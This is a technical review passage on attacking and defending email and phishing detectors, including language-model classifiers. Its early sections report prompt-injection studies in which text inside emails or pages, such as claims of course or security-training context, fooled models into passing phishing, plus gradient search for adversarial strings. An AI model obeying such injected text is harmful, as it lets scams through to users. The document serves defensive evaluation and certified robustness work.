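A large language model can judge email without special training. The provider puts the email into a prompt (the text given to the model) and asks whether the email is phishing. Because the provider's instructions and the attacker's email reach the model as one stream of text, the model may follow an instruction in the email as if the provider had written it. Older classifiers don't have this weakness. Security researchers call the attack prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of the weights, and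 only has to guess that a language model will read the email.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. On 2,000 ordinary emails, half of them phishing, the models were 95%, 94% and 88% accurate, respectively. The researchers then ran three tests on phishing emails. In the first, they had GPT-4o rewrite 189 emails in polished business language. In the second, they injected six kinds of instruction into each of the rewritten emails, and in the third, they injected one kind into 1,000 original emails. The injected text said, for instance, that the model's task had changed or that a security system had already approved the email.

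| Share of phishing emails missed | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 rewritten emails, no injection | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| The same emails with six injections each | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 original emails with one injection | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |

Hasan and colleagues present all of these as successful attacks, but the injections in the first two rows often seem to have backfired. GPT-4o and Claude missed fewer of the rewritten emails once they contained an instruction, presumably because ordinary business mail doesn't include instructions for classifying it. The 12.3% for Grok-3 is also hard to interpret, because Hasan and colleagues don't report how many of those 1,000 emails the model missed without the injection, and it had misjudged 12% of the ordinary emails anyway.

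The attacker in these tests used fixed messages and didn't revise the ones that failed, so the low rates don't show that the models are safe. A more immediate problem is that every model flagged far more legitimate mail than email users could tolerate. In a sample of 170 legitimate English emails, GPT-4o flagged 10.0%, Claude 2.4% and Grok-3 24.1%. Claude's average rate rose to 24.1% on Bangla, Chinese and Hindi translations of the emails.

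Injection worked much better in a study of phishing websites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages for ten well-known brands. They tried 25 messages in eight parts of the page, with one message per page, which made 2,000 pages. A visitor wouldn't see some of these parts, but a model would read them. Without a message, all four models identified every page as phishing in repeated trials. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any answer other than phishing, including a refusal or an unreadable answer.

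The researchers also tested a defense called InjectDefuser, which marks the page's content as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions there. It can also look up the brand's real domains and give them to the model, and it checks that the model's answer has the right format. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and the false-positive rate on 250 little-known legitimate sites.

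| Model | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | False positives, basic prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The most effective messages claimed that the page was part of a university course, a research project or security training, rather than giving the model orders. With the basic prompt, they fooled Grok 4 Fast 97.3% of the time. Such claims are hard to screen out because they are sometimes true: many companies send their staff fake phishing emails as training.

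GPT-5 had the best result, 0.3%, but its rate rose to 8.9% when Koide and colleagues added messages to copies of 25 real phishing sites. They used the same messages with and without InjectDefuser, so they didn't test any written specifically to get past it. Some of the successful attacks would matter less in practice, because a provider could quarantine anything for which the model returns no usable verdict.

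These percentages don't apply directly to email, because the websites came with screenshots and web addresses, the messages were different, and the models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. But the same kind of attack is possible, since HTML emails can also contain text that the program reads and the recipient doesn't notice. Speed is another obstacle for mail providers, as GPT-5 with InjectDefuser took almost 15 seconds per website.

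### What open weights give the attacker

Anyone can download DistilBERT, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3. If a provider uses one of them without further training, an attacker can get white-box access by downloading the detector's exact weights, without stealing them or spending weeks on reverse engineering. The attacker lacks only the provider's prompt.

When a provider fine-tunes the model on its own mail, the new weights are private, but the attacker still has the original model. The attacker can use that model as a surrogate and bring it closer to the real detector by training it on public phishing collections. Nasr and colleagues measured how well attacks on a copy transferred to the file-type model Magika, but none of these email studies measured transfer.

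An attacker who has the weights can also use gradients to search for a string of text that changes the model's answer, which is a stronger form of injection than guessing which instruction might work. Zou, Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 to make chatbots answer harmful requests. They used the gradient to shortlist replacements at each position, much as *HotFlip* had done, and then ran the model to find the best one. Some of the strings they found on open models also worked on closed ones. The email and website studies used only messages that people could have written by hand, so their success rates are probably well below the worst case for the open models.

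The strings from such a search often look like gibberish, which might alert a recipient or a simple filter. The attacker can require the text to read naturally, but this leaves fewer strings to choose from.

### Checking the claimed identity

All these attacks work because the detector's verdict depends on wording the attacker controls. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a detector that relies on a fact the attacker can't reword. It works out whom the email claims to be from, looks up that organization's domains in a knowledge base, and compares them with the sender's domain. It also checks whether the email urges the recipient to do something. The detector flags an email that claims to come from a bank, asks the reader to log in and arrives from example.net, because the knowledge base doesn't list example.net as one of the bank's domains.

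This removes much of the benefit of typos, synonyms and harmless padding, because changing the email's wording doesn't make example.net belong to the bank. To pass the comparison legitimately, the attacker would need one of the bank's own domains.

The attacker can still interfere with how the detector identifies the claimed sender, because this step relies on a learned model reading the email. If the model misses the claim or picks the wrong organization, the detector looks up no domains or the wrong ones, while the recipient may still see the impersonated organization's name. Koide and colleagues tested this step separately on 40 web pages with nearly invisible injected text. The text disrupted brand identification in 2.5% to 12.5% of cases, depending on the model, and GPT-5 had the highest rate.

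A knowledge base can also be incomplete. It can list the domains of large banks and delivery companies, but it may not include Ana's small firm. It has to include every outside company that sends mail for an organization, or the detector will raise false alarms about emails like Ana's newsletter.

Email from Ana's hijacked account passes the comparison too, as does a forged address at the correct domain unless DMARC exposes it.

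## Measuring robustness by attacking the detector

The share of malicious emails that get past a detector ranges from none to all across published attacks. Much of that variation comes from how researchers ran the tests, so it helps to define what a test should measure and then ask how close a test can come to measuring it.

### Worst-case error

Let A(x) be the set of all versions of a malicious email x that the threat model allows, including the unchanged one. Let miss(x′) be 1 if the detector passes the version x′ and 0 if it flags it. For n malicious emails:

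worst-case error = (1/n) · Σ max miss(x′), with x′ ranging over A(x)

The maximum is 1 if any allowed version gets through, so the sum counts the emails that the attacker can get past the detector. Legitimate emails don't appear in the formula because the attacker can't edit them. The tester measures the false-positive rate separately, on unaltered mail.

The attacker can use a different trick on each email. Many studies instead run each attack on the whole test set and report a separate success rate for each. Suppose that, out of 100 emails, typos get emails 1 to 30 past the detector and synonyms get emails 21 to 50 past it. Each attack succeeds 30% of the time, but an attacker who can choose between them for each email succeeds 50% of the time. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, avoid this mistake with image classifiers by running several attacks on every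 image and keeping the smallest successful change.

Studies report the outcome as an attack success rate or as robust accuracy. The attack success rate is usually the share of flagged malicious emails that the attack gets past the detector. Robust accuracy is the share of test emails that the detector still classifies correctly after an attack on each of them. If all the test emails are malicious, this is the true-positive rate under attack. For example, Kulal and colleagues' logistic regression caught 443 of 498 phishing emails, and the attack got 431 of those past it. The attack success rate was 97% (431/443), and the robust accuracy was 2.4% (12/498).

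A detector can have a low attack success rate and still miss most malicious emails. If it flags only 20 of 100 malicious emails and an attack gets 2 of those 20 through, the attack success rate is 10%, but 82 emails reach their targets. Allagan and colleagues counted evasions only among phishing sites that their classifiers had caught, to separate ordinary misses from successful attacks. This is reasonable as long as the study also reports how many sites the classifiers caught before the attack.

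### An attack gives only an upper bound

An attack that gets an email past the detector proves that the detector can fail on that email, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one might succeed. Ruling out every allowed change to the email requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the detector.

Suppose a detector flags 100 malicious emails. An attack evades it on 40 of them, and a proof shows that no attack within the threat model can evade it on another 25. The detector's true robustness on these emails is therefore between 25% and 60%. Whether the remaining 35 can evade it is unknown. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a stronger proof could raise the lower one.

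Most studies report only the upper bound on robust accuracy, which can be well above the true value. Scionis and colleagues tested one image classifier with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks with fixed settings, and measured a robust accuracy of 20.3%. Their own combination of attacks lowered this to 16.8% with 4,000 passes through the model per image, 15.7% with 8,000 and 15.5% with 12,000. The small final drop suggests that more passes with these attacks would lower the accuracy only slightly, but a different kind of attack might lower it further.

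Upper bounds also make comparisons between detectors less certain than they look. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if even an attack that takes little compute pushes its robust accuracy below the old model's under a thorough attack. That shows the new model does worse against these particular attacks, but both numbers are upper bounds, and the old model's true robustness could be lower still. In the example with 100 emails, the first detector's true robustness could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, so a rival that an attack had reduced to 50% might be better or worse. To rank them with certainty, the tester would need to prove that one detector's robust accuracy stays above the level to which an attack has already reduced the other's.

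### Security evaluation curves

A robustness figure applies to only one limit on the attacker. Biggio and colleagues recommend measuring performance at many limits and plotting the results as a security evaluation curve. For email, the horizontal axis can be the number of changes the attacker may make, and the vertical axis the share of malicious emails the detector still flags. The curve starts at the ordinary true-positive rate and cannot rise. It shows the true worst case only if the attack finds the fewest changes each malicious email needs to evade the detector.

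Two detectors' curves can cross, as in this made-up example with ten malicious emails:

| Changes allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by detector A | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Flagged by detector B | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

A would score better on an ordinary test and on a test that allowed one change, but B is better against an attacker who can make two or more.

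*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) compared two logistic regression spam filters trained on mail from 2007. One was ordinary, while the other could not give any word a negative weight, so no word could count as evidence that an email was legitimate. On unmodified mail, the ordinary filter was 99.7% accurate and the restricted one 93.6%. A white-box attacker could get every spam email past the ordinary filter by adding four words to each. No number of added words could get a flagged email past the restricted filter, but an attacker could still evade it by removing suspicious words.

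Biggio and colleagues' eight spam filters performed about equally well on an ordinary test. Under attack, a logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary clearly outperformed the others at every number of changes until it also failed. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same pattern, in which similar filters deteriorated at different speeds.

Rankings can change a lot along the curve. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on the attacker, 17 of 20 defended models on one image benchmark moved by at least five places. Rankings also depend on how a change is measured. The model that ranked first when the attacker could alter every pixel slightly ranked in the bottom half under three other measures. A detector that withstands many typos could still be weak against a few synonyms, so it needs a separate curve for each kind of change.

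### Attacks designed with the defense in view

An attack is adaptive if its designer studied the defense and built the attack to beat it. Ready-made attack programs have a fixed goal and fixed methods, so a defense can block those methods without making evasion harder for an attacker who uses others.

In *Non-Negative Networks*, a gradient attack got 95.4% of malicious files past MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. On the other 4.6%, the network's score was so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to exactly 1, which made the gradient zero and left the search with no direction to follow. This failure doesn't show that those files were robust, because an attacker with the weights could leave out the network's last step, which squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and follow the gradient of the number before it.

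For years, researchers have mistaken defenses that merely hide the gradient for robust ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this history, which mostly concerns images. Carlini and Wagner showed early on that adaptive attacks could evade ten methods of detecting altered inputs. Another group examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and got around the seven that relied on obscured gradients. A later study broke thirteen defenses published between 2018 and 2020.

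In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing robustness. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes it, testers should adapt the attack to the defense, use several kinds of attack, and check that each attack has run until it stops improving. AutoAttack became popular because it includes varied attacks and automatic checks. But its settings are fixed, so it can't adapt to defenses invented later.

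*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured robustness can depend on the choice of attack. It examines an image classifier that has a "dummy" class for every real one, such as a dummy cat beside the real cat. The classifier is trained to favor the dummy cat for altered images of cats, and the system then reports a dummy cat as a cat. AutoAttack alters an image until any other class scores higher than "cat". The dummy cat is the easiest class to raise, so the attack stops there and the final answer is still correct. DAWA lowers the scores of the real and dummy classes together. The table shows the robust accuracy of one such classifier under each attack.

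| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| C&W, a general-purpose gradient attack | 71.7% |
| MIFPE, another | 63.1% |
| PGD, another | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack | 56.8% |
| Adaptive attack, 100 steps | 35.6% |
| Adaptive attack, 1,000 steps | 26.4% |

All six figures are valid upper bounds on the same classifier's robustness, and only the lowest is of much interest. On a leading version of the defense, measured robustness fell from 58.6% to 29.5%. No attack can certify robustness, although Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the 58.6% figure.

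Email defenses have had easier tests. The attacks on Kulal and colleagues' spelling corrector and Koide and colleagues' InjectDefuser weren't adaptive.

Miller and colleagues point out that an adaptive test lets the attacker move last, and that a defender who knew about the new attack could presumably respond. But the improved detector would then need a new adaptive test. A white-box attacker also moves last in practice, because the attacker can study a finished detector before sending anything.

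### Common errors in email studies

The most common problem is that studies don't fix the false-positive rate. A detector can look robust just because it flags more mail, and one that flags everything has perfect robust accuracy on malicious emails. The restricted spam filter in *Non-Negative Networks* benefited from flagging more mail. The reported results imply that it flagged about 7% of the legitimate emails in the 2007 collection, while the ordinary filter flagged under 1%. In Ben's mailbox of 10,000 legitimate emails, 7% would be roughly 700 false alarms. The restricted filter's resistance to added words is a real advantage, but the comparison doesn't show how much spam it would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate.

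Giving every detector the same threshold doesn't solve this, because the same threshold can produce a different false-positive rate in each. Allagan and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 0.5 for all four of their phishing-website classifiers. Biggio and colleagues averaged performance over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, which treats their filters equally, but a mail provider would find most of that range unacceptable.

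Many test sets are also about half malicious, which inflates any measure that depends on the share of phishing. If a detector catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail, 95% of its flags are correct when half the mail is phishing, but only 68% are when a tenth is. Hasan and colleagues tested their language models on a balanced set and on one with 10% phishing. The prompt that produced accuracies of 88% to 95% on the balanced set had an average F1 score of 0.657 on the 10% set. F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. F1 isn't directly comparable with accuracy, but 0.657 is clearly poor.

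*PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, has 975 test sets in which 0.05% to 5% of the sites are phishing. Classifiers scored much worse as that share fell toward realistic levels. Reporting the true-positive and false-positive rates separately avoids this problem, because neither rate depends on the share of phishing sites.

Old mail is harder to avoid, since companies rarely publish their email. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) lists the main public collections, which include Enron, SpamAssassin and three spam collections from 2005 to 2007. Biggio and colleagues, *Randomized Prediction Games* and *Non-Negative Networks* all used the 2007 collection, which covers about three months of mail, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a different collection. These emails also predate DMARC, so tests on them can't show how a detector would use DMARC results.

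Researchers often take legitimate mail from one collection and phishing from another, so a detector can do well by learning to tell the collections apart. Ahmed and Pourmoafi combined six public sources, some containing only phishing and one only legitimate mail, which may partly explain why both of their detectors were about 99% accurate on ordinary test mail. In their attack test, DistilBERT missed 15 of 163 altered phishing emails, or 9%. With so few emails, sampling error alone means the true rate for similar emails could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

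Other studies make detectors look weaker than they are by counting attacks that ruin the email. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, note that too much disguise can make spam unreadable, which defeats its purpose. Miller and colleagues criticize image studies that count an attack as successful even though a person would find the altered image suspicious or couldn't tell what it showed. For small images, *Non-Negative Networks* set a maximum change after inspecting altered examples and counted any attack that exceeded it as a failure. An email test could set a similar limit by having people read altered emails.

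### What Imam's review found

Imam searched Google Scholar for studies that used machine learning against email spoofing and got 1,190 results, 747 of them from 2020 to 2024. After screening titles, abstracts and full texts, Imam found 17 relevant studies and analyzed 11. Only two had tested their detectors against adversarial attacks. Imam names worst-case robustness, where the attacker knows a lot about the target, as an open issue.

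The two studies are by Gascon and colleagues and by Evans and colleagues. Their relabeled emails weren't worst-case attacks, so none of the 11 studies measured worst-case robustness. The study by Gascon and colleagues also appeared in 2018, before the period the review covers.

"Two out of 11" is a rough figure for other reasons too. Imam's tables describe only eight of the studies. One of those eight predicts which people are likely to fall for a scam, and another reports no experimental results, so neither is a tested detector. The search also required the phrase "email spoofing", which would exclude much work on spam and phishing. Still, the conclusion would change only if a wider search found many worst-case tests of spoofing detectors.

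Imam's own experiment shows another error: attacking a detector that never worked. Such an attack can't reveal much about robustness, because the detector has almost no accuracy to lose. The main dataset had 1,000 emails with 12 properties each, including SPF, DKIM and DMARC results. On clean data, a random forest was 53% accurate and a language model 50%, about as good as guessing. Flipping some of the training labels lowered the random forest's accuracy to 48%. Imam blames the poor quality of the dataset, which was the only one of its kind that the search for data turned up.

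### A protocol for a white-box test

A sound white-box test of a spoofing detector would follow these steps:

1. Write down the threat model before running any attack. An outsider, a known-sender attacker and an intruder in Ana's account each need their own list of what they can change, what it costs, and what they can't touch.

2. Collect recent mail with complete headers. Train the detector on the older part and test it on the newer part, with legitimate and spoofed mail from the same period and, as far as possible, the same mail systems.

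3. Set the threshold on legitimate emails that played no part in training, at a false-positive rate that users could tolerate, such as 0.01%. This takes a lot of mail. Even if the detector flags none of 30,000 legitimate emails, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.01%.

4. Measure the true-positive rate on unaltered spoofed emails. If the detector does little better than chance, fix it before testing its robustness.

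5. Attack the whole system, including any spelling corrector, authentication check or second classifier, with full knowledge of the weights and threshold. Use an exact search where the detector allows one. Otherwise, combine several kinds of search with at least one attack designed for this detector, and keep the cheapest success for each email.

6. Check that the attack itself works. Give it more time and more starting points until the results stop improving. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so if a black-box attack gets more emails through, the white-box search needs repair.

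7. Turn the changed features back into real emails and send them through a test server, so that the Received lines and authentication results are genuine. Run the detector again on what arrives, and ask people whether each email is still believable and still makes its request. Count an evasion only if the email passes both checks.

8. Publish a security evaluation curve for each attacker at the fixed false-positive rate, along with the number of emails and the variation between senders. If a certificate is available, plot its lower bound on the same chart.

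## Proving that small edits cannot change the verdict

A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit alters the detector's verdict on an email. For a linear filter, researchers can compute a certificate by sorting the weights. Large language models are too complicated for an exact search, so researchers change the detector instead. In randomized smoothing, the model classifies many randomly altered copies of the email, and the most common label becomes the verdict. Simple bounds limit how much an edit can shift the share of copies given each label, regardless of how the model works internally.

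### Voting on shortened copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, smooth a text classifier by deleting words at random, a technique that their group had first used on malware. The detector handles an email in five steps:

1. Copy the email and delete each word with probability p, deciding separately for each word. With p = 0.90, a 228-word email shrinks to about 23 words.
2. Run the classifier on what remains and record its verdict.
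3. Do this for 1,000 copies. The most common verdict is the detector's answer.
4. Make 4,000 new copies and count the votes again, to estimate what share of all possible copies would get that verdict.
5. Convert the share into a certified radius, the number of word edits that can't change the answer.

The classifier is RoBERTa, a language model that the team trained further on shortened texts so that it could handle fragments. Because the 4,000 copies are only a sample, step 4 calculates a cautious lower limit on the share of all possible copies that would get the same verdict. If all 4,000 get the same verdict, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of all possible copies would too. If the two rounds of voting favor different verdicts, the detector reports a radius of zero.

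### The bound for added words

Suppose the classifier flags 95% of the shortened copies of a spoofed invoice, and the attacker adds six harmless words. With p = 0.90, the chance that all six are deleted from a copy is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Those copies are the same as shortened copies of the original invoice, so the classifier flags 95% of them. Even if it missed every copy that kept an added word, it would still flag 0.9⁶ × 0.95 = 50.5% of all copies, and the majority verdict would stand. With seven added words the figure drops to 45%, and the proof fails.

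If the classifier flags a share s of the copies before the attack and the attacker adds r words, then:

share flagged afterwards ≥ pʳ · s

The email stays flagged as long as pʳ · s is above 0.5, which means:

r < log(0.5 / s) / log(p)

The argument does not depend on which words the attacker adds, where they go or how the attacker found them. Someone who has the weights can pick the most damaging words, but the bound already covers the case where every surviving word does as much damage as possible.

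### Removed and replaced words

Replacing words can do more harm than adding them. If the attacker replaces r words, the copies that have lost all r of them are the same before and after the attack. The other copies make up a share of 1 − pʳ. In the worst case, the classifier flagged all of these before the attack and passes all of them after it, so the share of flagged copies falls by 1 − pʳ.

The general formula in *CERT-ED* covers any mix of edits. It compares the text whose votes the detector has counted with some other text. Let a be the number of words that only the other text has, c the number that only the counted text has, and u the number that differ because of a replacement:

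share for the other text ≥ p^(a − c) · (s − 1 + p^(u + c))

This is easy to apply backwards because Huang and colleagues count votes on the email that arrived and ask about the original, which an attacker may have edited. Their formula for deletions therefore covers an original with words that the received email lacks. A tester usually starts with an unedited malicious email and asks about the versions an attacker could make from it. For the tester, the formula labeled "deletions" covers added words, and it gives the same pʳ · s as before.

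The worst case for any mix of r edits is that all of them are replacements. With only two possible verdicts, the certified radius for a mix is the largest whole number below log(1.5 − s) / log(p). This table shows how many edits of each kind a tester can cover with the proof when p = 0.90.

| Copies flagged before the attack | Added words | Removed words | Any mix of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 3 |
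| 95% | 6 | 21 | 5 |
| 99% | 6 | 37 | 6 |

Removing words helps the attacker little because the classifier already reaches its verdict from fragments of the email. For a provider that counts votes on the email it received, the first two columns swap.

### Results on spam

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the public SpamAssassin collection, with 2,378 test emails that averaged 228 words. At a deletion rate of 90%, the smoothed detector was 97.81% accurate, compared with 98.02% for the same language model without smoothing, a difference of five emails. The median certified radius was 6, so for at least half of the emails no combination of six added, removed or replaced words could change the verdict.

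They also attacked both detectors on 1,000 sampled emails. Before the attacks, the unprotected model was 97.59% accurate and the smoothed one 97.20%.

| Attack | What it changes | Unprotected | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces words | 36.20% | 95.45% |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words | 54.55% | 94.70% |
| DeepWordBug | Alters letters | 80.20% | 94.30% |
| Clare | Adds, removes and replaces words | 92.05% | 95.20% |
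| BAE-I | Adds, removes and replaces words | 94.80% | 94.90% |

The gap under TextFooler is impressive, but these results are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, from attackers who saw the detector's confidence but not its weights. The researchers also stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. The same group later tested 200 emails with a limit of two hours and 3,000 queries per email, and TextFooler lowered the smoothed detector's accuracy only from 97% to 95%. The short time limit therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

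Noisy scores may have hindered the attacks. In the tests, the smoothed detector voted on only 100 copies of each email, so its confidence moved in steps of one percentage point and changed from one query to the next. This made it hard to measure whether swapping a single word helped. A white-box attacker could average over many more copies in private or follow the gradient of the language model itself.

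The certificate doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for an attack, but it guarantees much less. A radius of 6 would cover the four added words that got past the ordinary filter in *Non-Negative Networks*, but not the 30 to 50 changes in Biggio and colleagues' attack.

### The radius has a ceiling

Training a better classifier can't raise the radius indefinitely. Even if every copy gets the same verdict, so that s = 1, the proof needs pʳ to stay above 0.5. The radius is therefore always below:

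log(0.5) / log(p)

This comes to 6 whole words at p = 0.90, 13 at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99. Only deleting more of the email raises the ceiling, and eventually too little text remains to classify. The table combines the ceilings with the measured results on SpamAssassin.

| Deletion rate | Words left of 228 | Ceiling | Median radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 | 3 | 3 | 97.81% |
| 90% | 23 | 6 | 6 | 97.81% |
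| 95% | 11 | 13 | 10 | 97.81% |
| 99% | 2 | 68 | 25 | 84.19% |

At 80% and 90%, the typical email already reaches the largest radius the formula allows, so the formula limits the result. At 99%, the limit is the classifier, which receives about two words and loses more than 13 percentage points of accuracy, and the median radius is far below the formula's maximum. To cover 50 edits, p would need to be about 0.986, which leaves about 3 words of a 228-word email.

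Only 11 random words were enough for 97.81% accuracy on SpamAssassin, which Huang and colleagues call the simplest of their five datasets. A lot of bulk spam can probably be recognized from any handful of its words. A spoofed invoice that reads like Ana's real ones would be much harder to recognize from fragments.

Short emails are another problem. On news articles averaging 38 words, which the classifier sorted into four topics, the median radius never rose above 3. At a deletion rate of 99%, accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing. A brief request to pay an invoice is closer to 38 words than to 228.

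The ceiling also depends on letting a simple majority decide. To keep false positives down, a mail provider may want to flag an email only if, say, 80% of the copies look malicious. Then pʳ has to stay above 0.8, and the ceiling at p = 0.90 falls from 6 words to 2. Huang and colleagues report accuracy but not a false-positive rate, so their results don't show what radius would be left at a false-positive rate that users could tolerate.

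An attacker who makes seven edits may still fail to change the verdict. The proof covers the worst possible classifier, one whose output any surviving edited word can change, and real classifiers are usually less fragile. Proving more than the ceiling allows would require information about the classifier itself.

### Deleting more from longer emails

Longer emails can spare a larger share of their words, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length instead of fixing it. For an email of n words, the rate is the larger of a minimum rate and 1 − k/n, where k is the number of words to keep on average. On SpamAssassin, with a minimum rate of 90%, k is 23. A 460-word email then has a deletion rate of 95%, which raises its ceiling from 6 edits to about 13.

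This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The original and edited emails then produce identical copies with different probabilities, even when all the edited words have been deleted. AdaptDel therefore calculates the worst result that any classifier with the observed vote could give at the new rate. It repeats the calculation for every combination of additions, removals and replacements, and raises the number of edits until one combination could reverse the verdict.

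A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts emails into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep from each email in a group. On SpamAssassin, it used four groups. The best number was the one that gave the largest radius at which the detector still correctly classified and certified at least 75% of the training emails.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, deletion rate 90% | 97.81% | 5.03 |
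| AdaptDel, minimum rate 90% | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| AdaptDel, minimum rate 95% | 97.69% | 11.58 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius of CERT-ED, but most of the gain seems to come from deleting more words rather than from how it chooses the rate. AdaptDel reaches almost the same radius with a minimum deletion rate of 95%, and makes about 18 fewer errors on the 2,378 test emails. CERT-ED's median radius was 10 at a fixed rate of 95%, so adapting the rate to length does help, but less than the comparison with a 90% baseline suggests. In the attack tests, Huang and colleagues found AdaptDel and CERT-ED about equally robust.

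### A proof without random copies

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, look inside the classifier instead of averaging over copies. Their method relies on the Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Here the unit is one character added, removed or replaced, and the output is the gap between the scores of the top verdict and the runner-up. Dividing one by the other gives the radius:

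certified radius = gap between the scores / Lipschitz constant, rounded down

If the gap is 3.4 and one edit can change it by at most 1, three edits can't close it. The constant for a whole network is the product of the constants for its layers. During training, each layer's output is divided by that layer's constant, which keeps the product at 1 or below. Without this step the network was more accurate, but its constant was too large for the method to prove anything.

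The certificate holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence, and computing it takes a single run of the network, which lasts a few thousandths of a second. However, the method makes the classifier less accurate. The best classifier of news topics was 74.8% accurate, and the method proved that 38.8% of the test articles would keep their correct verdict after any one-character edit, and 13.9% after any two. The method did better on fake news, where the classifier was 95.9% accurate and the method certified 88.9% of the articles against one edit, but only 4.3% against ten.

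To measure how much the proof missed for single edits to the news articles, the team ran the classifier on every one-character variant of each article. They found that 62.1% of the articles were robust, while the proof could certify only 38.8%. Their best attack gave an estimate of 62.2%, much closer than the proof's, but they needed the exhaustive check to know this. That check took 29 seconds per article and was impractical for two edits.

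Characters are also a small unit for measuring an email attacker's changes. Adding the word "regards" and a space takes eight character edits, but is one edit under a certificate measured in words. The method doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind RoBERTa and other current language models. Their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit, and the proof can't yet handle the way they group characters into larger pieces before processing them.

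Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their Lipschitz method with the earlier malware version of random deletion. On the news articles, deletion cut the classifier's accuracy from 74.8% to 48.2% and certified 4.6% against one edit. But they applied deletion to networks that had not been trained on shortened text, whereas Huang and colleagues train all their smoothed models on it. Even so, deletion certified more than the Lipschitz method on short movie-review sentences, 22.4% against 14.6%. Huang and colleagues write in *AdaptDel* that the Lipschitz approach gives significantly lower accuracy and robustness than smoothing. Smoothing is more practical for a spam filter built on a language model, mainly because it works with any classifier. Neither group has tested the Lipschitz method on email.

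### Cheaper and narrower certificates

Smoothing requires a lot of computation because of the 5,000 copies. On a high-end A100 graphics processor, CERT-ED took 3.3 seconds per SpamAssassin email, AdaptDel 4.1 and AdaptDel+ 1.9. At CERT-ED's speed, a provider certifying a million emails an hour would need more than 900 of these processors. The provider could certify only a test set, but it would still have to run the vote on every email, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed detector and not to the model alone.

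Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certification step for new inputs with one run of the model. They first compute full certificates for a few hundred sample inputs to set a cutoff. A new input counts as certified if the model's confidence on a single randomly altered copy is above that cutoff. The guarantee is weaker because it limits mistakes only on average. Over many inputs, at most 5% may be counted as certified even though the attacker has flipped their verdict.

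They tried this on news topics with CERT-ED as the full certificate.

| Edits covered | Full certificate | Single-run approval | False approvals, as a share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The last row shows why an average can mislead. At five edits, the method approved 4.5% of the articles. False approvals amounted to 3.3% of all articles, which is within the overall limit of 5%, but nearly three in four of the approvals may have been mistaken.

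Another problem is that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the edits as insertions but use a formula that holds when the attacker removes words. According to that formula, if no copy of the original led to a false approval, no copy would do so after an insertion either. This can't be right, because a single inserted word survives in some of the copies and can mislead the classifier there. The figures therefore probably describe protection against removed words, which is the easier case.

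An average guarantee is a poor fit for email. It assumes that the unedited inputs resemble the sample, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control which inputs arrive. But someone who sends spoofed email writes the original message as well as the edits, so they can keep sending the kind of message on which the shortcut fails.

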